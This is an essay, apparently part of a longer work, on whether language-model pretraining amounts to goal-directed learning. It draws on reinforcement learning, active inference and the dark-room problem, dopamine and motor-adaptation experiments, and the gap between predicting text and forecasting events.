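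The two procedures also produce different results when the next token is uncertain. Suppose a certain phrase is followed by "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%. Imitation leads the model to assign them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which minimize the average loss. A model that samples from those probabilities would match the text 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always choosing "tea" would match it 60% of the time, so a reward of 1 for each match teaches the model to do that. The model then guesses correctly more often, but its probabilities no longer reflect how likely "coffee" is.

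Patel spoke of a reward in proportion to how well the model predicted the token, which may not mean 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. If the reward for a match is 1/p, or 4 in the three-token example, the average update is exactly the imitation update. But then the reward for a correct guess is larger the less likely the model thought that guess was, which is an odd way to reward success. Another option is to treat the whole set of probabilities as the model's action and make the reward the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. That is the usual loss with its sign reversed. The training procedure can follow the slope of this reward directly only because it has the correct token, and a reinforcement learner is not normally given that information.

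Even with these changes, the model's guess doesn't influence what comes next, which is the difference Sutton stressed. If a document states that the capital of Australia is Canberra and the model expected Sydney, its next input still contains "Canberra". Treating the whole document as one episode would add up the rewards, but each guess would still affect only its own reward, so the best guess at every point would stay the same. "Short horizon" is therefore slightly misleading. Taking the key in DQN's game is worthwhile only because the door comes later, whereas no guess in pretraining can be worthwhile because of something that comes later.

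Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of problem a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. The gambler has to learn which machine pays best, but pulling a lever doesn't change which machines are available next. Butlin denies that programs built for such problems are generally agents, even though they learn from rewards. If Butlin is right, Patel could show that imitation is reinforcement learning without showing that a pretrained model has a goal.

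Butlin applies his test to language models. When people use a pretrained model, each token it produces becomes part of its input, so choosing a token for the sake of later ones could be useful. But pretraining never gave the model a chance to learn to do this. A model that looks a few tokens ahead still doesn't meet his standard if it does so only to predict the next one better.

In reinforcement learning on whole answers, early tokens affect later ones, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. If a model learns to check its arithmetic before answering because answers that followed a check earned more reward, it meets Butlin's standard for action. It would still meet that standard after the developers froze its weights, because Butlin counts an output as an action based on the process that produced it, not on whether the system can still learn.

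Butlin's standard can conflict with the one Sutton adopted in 2016, which depends on what an observer finds useful. If a network is trained only to copy the moves of a superb chess program, an observer will predict its moves well by assuming that it is trying to win. Butlin denies that the network is an agent, because winning played no part in its own learning and explains its moves only through the program it copied. If the rules changed, the original program could learn from new wins and losses, while the copy would need new moves to imitate. Butlin's standard is therefore better for predicting what further training will do, although the observer's is better for predicting the next move. A pretrained model that imitates purposeful writers is in much the same position as the copy.

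### Active inference

DQN changes its estimates to reduce errors but chooses its actions to get rewards. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that reducing prediction error could explain both learning and action. On his view, living things change their predictions to fit what they sense, and they also act so that what they sense fits their predictions. He calls this active inference, and it belongs to a family of theories known as predictive processing, which treat the brain as constantly predicting its own sensory input.

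The quantity that falls is free energy, a term from statistics that here has nothing to do with fuel. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what it observed, the same formula as the loss of a language model. Working out surprise exactly is usually too hard, so the agent reduces a quantity that can never be smaller. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives it as

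free energy = divergence + surprise,

where the divergence measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes of an observation are from the beliefs that its model and the observation would justify. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise.

For example, a woman comes home thinking there is a 20% chance that the heating is off. If it is off, the house will feel cold with a probability of 0.9, and if it is on, with a probability of 0.1. Her model therefore gives cold a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The house feels cold, and her surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35 nats. Before she changes her mind, the divergence is 0.52 and free energy is 1.86. Given the cold, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the heating is off to 69%. The divergence is then zero and free energy is 1.35, which further thought can't reduce. But she can turn on the heating, and when the house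 feels warm, her surprise is −ln 0.74, or 0.30 nats.

Someone who expects her house to be warm but finds it cold can reduce her prediction error by changing her expectation or by turning on the heating. Only the second warms the house. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that generative AI also learns by prediction, but mostly from data that somebody else has chosen. During pretraining, a language model can reduce its error only by changing its predictions.

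If active inference is correct, reducing prediction error governs everything an animal does, including a person's decision to turn on the heating, so it is more than a training objective imposed from outside. But it isn't obvious why an agent that acts only to reduce prediction error would ever seek out interesting places.

### The dark-room problem

An animal that wanted only to avoid surprise could spend its life in a dark, silent room. Critics of predictive processing call this the dark-room problem. Whether it refutes the theory depends on exactly what the animal is reducing.

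Room A is always dark. In room B the light is on 80% of the time. An agent that simply wants its observations to be predictable will compare their entropy, which is the average surprise of someone who knows the odds. In room A this is zero. In room B it is

−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats.

The agent chooses room A and stays there.

Current versions of active inference use a different quantity to choose actions, expected free energy. One common way to write it is

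expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

Risk measures how far the outcomes that the agent expects from an action diverge from the outcomes that it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about its observations even if it knew the true state of the world. Assume that the agent can see perfectly well whether the lamp is on, so that ambiguity is zero in both rooms. The agent prefers light with a strength of 0.9, which means that the theory writes its preference as a probability of 0.9 for light and 0.1 for darkness. Its risk is then

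room A: 1 × ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.30 nats,
room B: 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.04 nats.

It now chooses room B, although room B is less predictable. If the preference changes and the rooms stay the same, the results are as follows:

| Preference for light | Risk in room A (nats) | Risk in room B (nats) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.04 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.36 | A |

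The choice switches to the dark when the preference falls to about 0.35. An agent with a preference of 0.1 stays in the dark, as many cave animals do.

The preference of 0.5 in the middle row amounts to no preference, but Room B still wins by 0.50 nats, exactly the entropy that counted against it before. The agent gains because seeing the light tells it whether the lamp is on. Seth, Millidge and colleagues rely on this feature in *Curious Inferences*. They divide expected free energy into one part that favours fulfilling prior beliefs and another that favours gaining information, and they argue that an agent minimising error over a long period has to be curious now. Such an agent may leave a dark room because what it learns outside will help it predict better later.

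Curiosity has limits, though. If the light in room B flickered at random and revealed nothing about any lamp, ambiguity there would be 0.50, and the two rooms would tie at 0.69. People also do many things that teach them very little and seem unlikely to improve their predictions in the long run. Sun and Firestone's examples in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) are replaying a favourite song and a terminally ill patient finally taking a long-planned trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain riding rollercoasters and reading poetry in detail, but they regard it as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not a hypothesis itself.

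A language model in pretraining can't make its text easier to predict, as an agent could by retreating to a dark room, because it doesn't choose the text. Sutton complained about this lack of influence. If engineers scored a model only on how well it predicted text it had written itself, it could bring its loss close to zero by writing the same word forever.

### Whether the preferences are goals under another name

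The explanation in the room example depends mostly on the preference of 0.9. Defenders of active inference often describe such numbers as expectations or prior beliefs, not as desires. If they are right, reducing prediction error may be the only goal an animal needs. If the numbers are desires, the theory assumes the animal's goals instead of explaining them.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation in which the three authors disagree. Friston answers that surprise depends on the predicting animal's model. A dark room has low entropy for an observer with no expectations, but it is very surprising for an animal that has evolved to expect light and variety. Similarly, someone who turns up to watch football and finds an empty stadium is surprised, even though their sensory input is very uniform.

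Chris Thornton, an information theorist, objects that this makes the explanation circular. If one can attribute whatever expectations one likes to an animal, anything it does will reduce its surprise, and the theory is true by definition. If one can't, the theory implies that the animal will go to the dark room. Friston accepts the tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which creatures are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here. In his view, the principle describes what living things have in common and is not a mechanism.

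The philosopher Andy Clark takes a position between them. He thinks the principle reveals a real unity beneath the variety of animal behaviour, but he worries that it is compatible with too many ways of living. He considers it an empirical question how much of a particular mind the principle explains and how much is due to the accidents of evolution and upbringing.

Thornton's objection seems right about explanation. Nobody could work out from the principle alone that people prefer lit rooms and some beetles prefer caves. One has to observe the creature or study its history. Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, concludes that the free energy principle might escape the dark-room problem, but only by becoming a highly idealised model that isn't literally true of the world.

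Sun and Firestone revived the dispute in 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*. If all that matters is prediction, hunger gives a person no reason to leave the dark room, because they can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier and then die. Sun and Firestone quote Klein's remark that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". They compare appeals to self-prediction with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky had answered that such a claim is either false or so flexible that it explains nothing. Sun and Firestone think the idea that people dance because they predict they won't stay still has the same weakness.

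Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that an animal needs optimistic predictions. A starving animal still predicts a normal level of blood sugar, and the resulting error drives it to look for food. One objection is that it could remove the error more easily by predicting low blood sugar. They answer that predictions differ in precision, the weight that the brain gives to them relative to the evidence. The brain acts to fulfil a very precise prediction despite contrary evidence, but revises an imprecise one. Precision also changes, and they say that a hunger striker's social or political expectations temporarily have higher precision than bodily ones. They conclude that there is no essential difference between a goal and a prediction.

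Sun and Firestone argued that whether a prediction is "optimistic" depends on what the person wants, so the explanation still relies on desires. A prediction of a feast is optimistic for most people, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. Someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to stop them. If predictions caused action by making themselves come true, this person would drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, would encourage them. Defenders could say that the pessimistic prediction has low precision and so doesn't drive action, but people can be very confident of a stock-market crash without doing anything to bring it about. So confidence about what will happen can't be what turns a prediction into a motive. The precision has to attach to something else, most naturally what the person wants.

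The delta rule gives another reason to keep preferences and forecasts separate. Suppose the agent's single number, 0.9, were both its preference for light and its forecast of light. In room A, the agent corrects the number after each dark observation, with a step size of 0.1. After ten observations the number would be 0.31, below the point at which the agent switches rooms. The agent would have come to prefer the dark merely by being in it. To prevent this, the number would have to stop responding to evidence, but then it would be a poor forecast. Klein makes a similar argument about thirst. "I drink water when I'm thirsty" must be almost impossible to revise if it is to keep a person looking for water, yet someone who learns that the tap water is contaminated has to revise it immediately.

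The risk formula avoids this difficulty by using two sets of numbers. In room A the agent gives light a probability of 0 in its forecast and 0.9 in its preferences. Evidence can change the forecast without changing the preference. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum use this separation to distinguish two theories that people often treat as one. The first relies on optimistic predictions and explains action with belief-like states alone. The second uses expected free energy and allows an agent to believe that it is in one state while wanting to be in another, which is how philosophers since David Hume have usually distinguished belief from desire. They argue that the second theory explains more but can no longer be said to do without desires.

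In expected free energy, writing a preference as a probability lets a single formula compare what the agent wants with what it expects, but this doesn't seem to turn the preference into a forecast. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) makes it fairly explicit that the minimum depends on preferences. In a laboratory task where people judge which way dots are moving, a modeller can assume they don't care about the direction, and minimising free energy then just means getting it right. An animal in its natural surroundings also needs preferences, and adding them to the model changes the minimum.

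Van de Cruys and colleagues still have a good point about where goals come from. A child who thinks of herself as brilliant at mathematics may treat this as something to live up to. If she keeps failing, she comes to treat it as an ordinary belief and revises it. A theory that starts with a fixed list of desires explains little about such cases, whereas a theory of learning might explain why one aim survives failure and another doesn't. That would show how prediction errors shape goals, but not that reducing those errors was the goal all along.

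Butlin draws much the same distinction, starting from machine learning. He imagines a chatbot, built on a model pretrained on human dialogue, that can predict how a user would respond to each thing it might say. He thinks this would take the chatbot a long way towards being an agent. It would still need to evaluate the conversations it predicts and use those evaluations to choose what to say.

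## How animals and people learn from prediction errors without reward

The rain program shows that a machine can learn from prediction errors without any reward, and experiments show that animals and people can too. They learn from errors about things with no value to them, sometimes even when the learning interferes with what they are trying to do. This matters because Sutton's case rests partly on animals. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "just a small veneer on the surface". If squirrels, rats and people learned only from rewards, that would support his view that learning starts with a goal.

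### Reward errors and sensory errors

Suppose someone likes two chocolate bars equally, chooses one from a vending machine, and gets the other. The bar is as good as they expected, so their reward prediction error is zero. But they expected to see a different wrapper, so they have a sensory prediction error, which is the difference between what a learner expected to sense and what it sensed.

In temporal-difference learning, the reward prediction error has the same form as the correction in DQN, the Atari program, but with values of situations instead of estimates for actions:

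reward + discount × value of the new situation − value of the old one.

The value of a situation is the discounted total of the rewards that the learner expects from then on. Suppose a monkey hears a tone at unpredictable times, and one step later it gets juice worth 1. The discount is 0.9. At first all the values are zero, so the tone produces no error and the juice produces an error of 1. Once the monkey has learned what the tone means, the tone has a value of 1, and the errors are

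tone: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9,
juice: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0,
no juice after the tone: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1.

The prediction error now occurs at the tone instead of the juice. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine, behave in much the same way. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded in macaques fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. They fired less when an expected reward did not come, and a fully expected reward did not change their firing.

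A value is a single number, so a rat that has learned only the value of a tone can't tell whether the tone will bring a sugar pellet or a banana one. A rat that learns only from reward prediction errors also can't learn that one worthless event follows another, because the error is zero throughout.

It was clear that errors matter in animal learning before anyone recorded these neurons. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then switched on a light along with the noise. The rats learned little about the light, although the shock followed it every time. The delta rule explains this, because if the noise already predicts the shock with a strength of 1 and the light adds 0, the total prediction is 1 and the error is 0. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and it tests whether an animal is learning from errors or just linking events that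 occur close together.

### Latent learning and neutral cues

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day and gradually made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only slightly. A third found none until the eleventh day. Until then it did about as badly as the second group, but within a day or so it was making about as few wrong turns as the first. These rats seem to have learned the layout before they had a reason to use it, which Tolman called latent learning.

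One objection is that the rats without food were still rewarded, because someone took them out of the maze when they reached the end. Sensory preconditioning, which W. J. Brogden introduced in 1939, is less open to this objection because the animal doesn't have to do anything. An experimenter repeatedly presents a light followed by a tone, without food, and later pairs the tone with food. If the rat then goes to the food port when it sees the light alone, it must have linked the light to the tone, because the light was never paired with food.

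Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, combined this method with blocking. Their rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. Then a new cue, C, accompanied A, and X followed as before. Because A already predicted X, there should have been no prediction error, and the rats should have learned nothing about C. But in eight rats, the experimenters had altered the dopamine neurons to fire in response to pulses of light, and they used the light to activate these neurons for one second as X began. They also paired A with another new cue, D, but in those trials the light came two or three minutes after X ended.

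All the rats then learned that X meant sugar pellets. In the final test, the eight rats spent more time at the food port during C than during D. Eight control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, showed no such difference. A well-timed burst of dopamine had apparently replaced the missing prediction error.

The burst taught the rats what C led to without making them value C itself. Sharpe and colleagues tested this because the rats would press a lever to have the same neurons stimulated, so the burst could have been a reward. When pressing a lever brought on C, the rats pressed no more than they did for D, although they did press for X, which had come with food.

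An earlier experiment from the same laboratory supports this reading. When the experimenters made rats ill after eating the pellets, the rats visited the food port less during C. The illness would not have changed a general sense that C was good, so C must have made the rats expect those pellets in particular. In the reverse experiment, the laboratory silenced dopamine neurons in 17 rats as one neutral cue ended and the next began. These rats later responded less to the first cue than to a control cue, while 24 rats with unaffected neurons responded equally to both. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, also found that blocking either of two types of dopamine receptor while rats experienced the pairs weakened what they learned.

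Stimulating neurons with light only crudely imitates their natural activity. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, instead measured dopamine in 14 rats as they experienced pairs of neutral cues, A then B and C then D. At first all four cues produced similar bursts of dopamine. Over 12 presentations the bursts shrank, but they shrank faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict. In five other rats, the experimenters then reversed the order without warning. The responses to B and D returned immediately even though the sounds were by now very familiar, so novelty could explain the overall decline but not the whole pattern.

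The evidence for sensory errors is still weaker than the evidence for reward errors in one respect. Neurons that signal reward errors fire less when an expected reward fails to arrive, but Costa and colleagues do not claim an equivalent dip for a missing neutral cue. Dopamine may signal many kinds of error, including reward errors, or the same neurons may mix several signals. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, add a further kind, errors in predicting the animal's own actions. On any of these views, the dopamine signal, which scientists have most often taken for the brain's measure of reward, also helps animals learn about events without reward.

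### Ten days in a virtual corridor

Sensory preconditioning teaches an animal one or two links. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, looked for broader changes in the brain. Mice ran on a ball while screens around them showed corridors with different wall textures, such as leaves or circles. Some of the mice were thirsty and could get water in one of the corridors. Others ran through the same corridors but weren't thirsty and got no water. The experimenters recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual part of the brain, before and after several weeks of this.

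For each neuron, they calculated how well its activity separated the two corridors:

d′ = (average in one − average in the other) / (half the sum of the two standard deviations).

A neuron that averages 5 units of activity among leaves and 3 among circles, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, has a d′ of (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. A neuron counted as selective if its d′ was above 0.3 or below −0.3. In one group of visual areas, the number of selective neurons rose after training, and it rose by a similar amount in the mice that never got water. Mice that saw only striped walls did not show this change. In a group of areas further forward in the brain, some neurons became active before an expected reward and stopped when it came. These neurons appeared only in the mice that had worked for water.

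Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the changes that occurred without reward were useful. Eleven mice spent 10 days running through textured corridors without rewards, seven spent those days in striped corridors, and five did neither. All of them then had five days to learn which of two textures meant water. The 11 mice that had already seen those textures began to tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for the water, while the other two groups did not. By the fifth day all three groups were doing well, so the earlier exposure made learning faster but did not improve final performance.

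Zhong and colleagues compare the mice's learning to pretraining a language model. The experiment supports Patel's argument that learning without a goal can prepare a system to learn with one. But unlike the dopamine experiments, it did not measure prediction errors. The visual system might have strengthened its responses to features that often occur together, which does not require prediction. The textures were also the same ones the mice later needed, so the study provides little evidence of how far the benefit carries over to something new.

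### Adapting against one's own intentions

The rats and mice had nothing to gain or lose from what they learned. *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006) describes people who kept learning something that made them worse at their task. Eighteen people turned their wrists to move a cursor to targets arranged in a circle, 45 degrees apart. The computer then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. After two bad misses, the experimenters explained the rotation to one group and told them to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise.

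Aiming at the neighbouring target worked immediately, but as people went on, they began to miss again, by more and more, in the clockwise direction. Mazzoni and Krakauer explain this with a forward model, a mechanism in the brain that predicts where a planned movement will take the cursor. When someone aims at the neighbouring target, the forward model predicts that the cursor will go there. It goes to the proper target instead, so the prediction is wrong by 45 degrees. If the brain corrects for 10 of those degrees by turning the hand further clockwise, the prediction error falls to 35 degrees, but the cursor now misses the proper target by 10 degrees. Reducing the prediction error therefore makes the person worse at the task.

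Over the first 24 movements, these people adapted about as much as a second group that did not know about the rotation and was just trying to hit the targets (30.4% against 34.9%, not a statistically significant difference). By the end they had adapted less than the second group (42.3% against 70%), perhaps because they had started looking for other ways to get the cursor back on target. All of them said afterwards that the task was frustrating, and none had realised what they were adapting to. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, a later study of the same conflict, also finds that automatic learning can override a deliberate strategy, but that people can change the strategy to get back on target.

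Morehead and colleagues (2017) found that people's movements adapt to an error even when they have no reason to correct it. In their experiments, the cursor always travelled at a fixed angle to one side of the target, wherever the hand went. The participants knew this and were told to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. Their hands still drifted in the opposite direction, without their noticing. The drift was about the same size across a wide range of angles, which doesn't fit the plain delta rule well, because under that rule doubling the error should double the correction. The angle could hardly have surprised the participants, who knew where the cursor would go, so the wrong prediction belonged to the system that controls movement, not to their beliefs.

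These results suggest that people can learn from a sensory prediction error regardless of their goals. But in most of these experiments the cursor also missed the target, which might affect even people who are trying to ignore the cursor. Kim and colleagues (2019) kept the cursor's angle the same and changed the size of the target. People adapted markedly less when the target was big enough for the cursor to land inside it, even though they had no control over the cursor and so had not achieved the hit themselves. Kim and colleagues suggested that a hit might weaken learning from the sensory error, or that a miss might be a second error that drives its own learning.

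Tsay and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effect of missing the target from the effect of the cursor taking the wrong path. They moved the target while the hand was on its way, so the cursor went exactly where the hand sent it but still missed. People didn't adapt automatically, so a miss doesn't seem to be enough by itself. When the cursor's path was also wrong, the size of the miss did affect how much people adapted. So did making the target flicker without moving it, probably because the flicker drew attention away from the cursor.

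Some researchers dispute that sensory error is the main driver of learning. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that errors in hitting the target drive both deliberate and automatic learning, and that the two compete. If someone removes most of the error by changing their aim, the automatic system has less left to correct. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* proposes that the automatic system corrects the gap between where people feel their hand is and where they meant it to go.

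None of these theories requires a reward, but they all give some role to a target or an intended movement. This fits Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment, in which the prediction depended on where people had chosen to aim. Their learning conflicted with the goal of hitting the proper target, but it would still have helped them send the cursor wherever they aimed. This kind of adaptation may have the function of keeping movements accurate, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, and such a function can conflict with what a person wants.

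### Prediction and correction in a new language

People often learn from prediction and from correction at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, tried to separate the two using small language models. They taught 102 adults an invented language of 13 words, with nouns such as "pleck" and "neep" for the pieces in a board game, without explaining its grammar. The learners heard 288 phrases a day, half of them ungrammatical, and judged each one before seeing a tick or a cross as feedback. The researchers scanned the learners' brains on the first day. On the seventh day, the learners judged 144 new phrases without feedback.

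The researchers trained several models with the same two-layer design on the same language. One learned to predict the next token, and another learned from labels to classify phrases as grammatical or not. A third did both, and a fourth learned to classify from rewards for correct answers. To compare a model with a brain, the researchers measured how much the brain's responses to each pair of phrases differed, and how much the model's internal states differed for the same pair. A model corresponds well to a brain if the same pairs produce similar responses in the brain and similar internal states in the model.

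The prediction model corresponded best with brain activity, even though the people were working to earn ticks. It uniquely explained the largest share of the variation in brain activity and led in eight of 12 brain networks. The reward-trained model judged grammar with an average peak accuracy of about 96%, but showed no significant correspondence with brain activity.

The feedback model was more useful for predicting which people would do well on the seventh day. Forecasts based on early answers alone had a correlation of 0.27 with final scores. Adding the brain activity that matched the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding the activity that matched the prediction model made no significant difference. This advantage for the feedback model seems less secure than the first result, because a simpler kind of regression gave almost identical correlations for the two sets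 of brain activity, 0.26 for prediction and 0.27 for feedback.

Yang and colleagues also warn that their models were trained on different text as well as different tasks. The prediction model saw only grammatical phrases, while the feedback model saw ungrammatical ones too. When they retrained the prediction model on 288 phrases, the number in the human task, its correspondence with the brain stayed the same, so the amount of text doesn't explain the result. But all 288 phrases were grammatical, so the lack of ungrammatical phrases might still explain it.

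Even without this difference, a match between a model and a brain would not show that they learned in the same way. Two students can learn the same layout of a city, one by walking around it and the other from a map. The people in the study also had a goal, feedback and presumably some wish to do well. The study suggests that more than correction shapes what people learn from a corrected task, which is a weaker claim than that they can learn a language by prediction alone.

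### Imitation in children and other animals

When Patel suggested that children start by imitating, Sutton said, "No, of course not." He argued that babies wave their hands and move their eyes in their first six months without being shown how, and that psychology recognises basic processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control but not for imitation. He also said that supervised learning, in which a learner gets examples of the right output, does not happen in nature. Squirrels don't go to school, he noted, and he described school as a late exception.

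His claim about newborns is fairly well supported. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 babies over their first nine weeks and found no good evidence of copying, contrary to a 1977 report by Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. In the 2016 study, babies were about as likely to stick out their tongues after seeing a different gesture as after seeing somebody stick out their tongue.

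His claim is much too strong for older children. In a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished for it copied less than the others, but the difference disappeared when Bandura offered the children treats for showing what the adult had done. Like Tolman and Honzik's rats, the children had all learned the actions before they had a reason to show it. Seeing the adult punished had only affected whether they performed them.

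Children also copy actions that aren't needed to get the result. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless prodding with a stick. When the box was transparent, making it visible that the prodding did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip it, while the children tended to copy it.

Some animals, like people, learn by copying an example. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. If he grows up without hearing an adult, he sings abnormally.

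Sutton made a better point in passing when he granted that a baby may want to produce the same sounds as its parents, but said it has no examples of the actions that produce them. A child who hears "ball" gets an example of the sound but isn't shown how to move its tongue and lips, so it has to try something, hear the result and compare that with the example. The finch, too, gets its standard from another creature but has to find out what its own actions do. A language model in pretraining doesn't have to do this, because the example and its output are both tokens. Its training is closer to supervised learning in the strict sense than most of what people call imitation in animals.

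Even so, animals get errors as informative as those in pretraining. Someone who sees the cursor land 45 degrees anticlockwise learns which way to correct and roughly how far. Mathematically, this is much like supervised learning, except that the right answer comes from the world instead of a teacher. Sutton would presumably call it prediction learning, which he accepts as basic. His claim that nature has no supervised learning is therefore easiest to defend if it means only that animals rarely get examples of the movements they should make.

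Patel's other argument came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. An Arctic hunter has to know how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. No one could work all this out in a lifetime, so the young copy their elders and perhaps make small changes. Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. How much imitation matters depends on what one wants to explain. Studying squirrels may tell us most of what we need to know about how the hunter learned to balance on ice, but not how he learned to make bait.

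### Hunger, attention and evolution

These experiments don't show that animals can learn without goals of any kind. The rats in the dopamine experiments were hungry, and food came later in the same box. A hungry animal in a strange place has good reason to notice everything, since anything might lead to food. Zhong and colleagues' recordings partly address this concern, because the mice that never got water in the corridors were not short of water. But those mice may still have been looking for a way out or watching for danger.

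Attention raises a similar problem. If a flickering target can weaken adaptation, how much someone learns from an error depends partly on what they attend to, which usually depends on what they want. In the laboratory, the experimenter makes sure that the animal gets the relevant experience. Zhong and colleagues, for example, fixed the mice's heads in place and surrounded the animals with screens. A wild mouse goes where it expects food or safety, so its needs strongly influence which events it sees and therefore which predictions it can correct.

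Evolution has also determined much of what an animal can learn, and how fast, before the animal hears any particular pair of sounds. A defender of Sutton could say that a rat learns about neutral cues only because ancestors that did so found more food. This is plausible, but the rat, like the bacterium following its chemical trail, gets no feedback on whether its way of learning helps its species find food. When cue B follows cue A, the rat can correct its prediction of B whether or not knowing this will ever be useful.

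## Predicting what people would say and predicting what will happen

When a rat learns that one sound follows another, the second sound corrects its prediction. Sutton objects that language models get no such correction from events. He told Patel that they merely mimic people, who do have models of the world. Predicting what people would say and predicting what will happen can give very different answers, and training on more text doesn't necessarily make those answers agree. But the two kinds of prediction overlap more than Sutton allowed, because people write a great deal about what has already happened.

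### One network, two possible targets

A model that learns from text estimates

P(next token | the text so far),

and a forecaster estimates

P(event | the information available beforehand).

Predictions of what people would say and of what will happen are both probabilities given some evidence, and the same kind of network can learn either. They differ in what corrects them, as the language model and the rain program do.

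Suppose that 90% of the articles that appear before a certain kind of rocket launch predict success, but only 60% of the launches succeed. The articles give no clue to which ones will fail. A perfect text predictor, asked to continue "Tomorrow's launch will", gives "succeed" a probability of 0.9. A forecaster trained on outcomes gives success a probability of 0.6. One way to compare them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and the expected scores are

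text predictor: 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33,
forecaster: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24.

The forecaster can't do better than 0.24 without knowing more about individual launches. The text predictor's extra 0.09 is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.6. A million more articles of the same kind would not reduce it.

Training on those articles would penalise the better forecast. A model that gave "succeed" a probability of 0.6 would have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.551 nats on the articles, against 0.325 for a model that gave it 0.9. On the launches themselves, the forecast of 0.6 has the lower loss, at 0.673 nats against 0.984. The Brier score and cross-entropy are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Neither measure therefore encourages exaggeration, but both reward accuracy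 only about the target the designer chose.

The figure of 0.9 is correct as a prediction about articles and is wrong only if read as the chance that the rocket will reach orbit. It also needn't match any journalist's confidence, since nine journalists certain of success and one certain of failure would produce the same number.

### Text written after the event

Now suppose the text to continue is a news report from the following day that begins "Yesterday's launch". If reporters cover every launch accurately, 60% of these reports describe a success, so the same perfect text predictor gives success a probability of 0.6. Someone who wants a good forecast should therefore ask it for the report instead of the preview.

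In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued against seeing language models as imitators. He pointed out that the internet contains the results sections of scientific papers and news of events that perhaps no human could have foreseen, and that a model in training has to assign probabilities to those words too. He added that text can be much harder to predict than to write. Someone listing products and their prime factors can choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and write 8,633 before the factors. A model reading from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict what comes next. Sutskever went further in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel from the same year, and said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

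The argument is most convincing for text that no person composed. A thermometer determines the next number in a temperature log, and a computer determines the output that follows a command in a record of a programming session, so predicting that number or output is predicting an event. Sutton could reply that the model didn't type the command, and that he wants learners to see what follows from their own actions. But that is an additional requirement, and the rain program doesn't meet it either.

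One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that what a training objective favours is poor evidence of what a network will learn. Trying to predict winning lottery numbers doesn't make people able to do it. A network has limited capacity and will tend to learn whatever lowers the loss most for the capacity it takes up. The easiest way to predict a writer's systematic mistakes, for example, may be to copy the process that led to them. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that tracking events can lower the loss, but not that any particular network tracks them.

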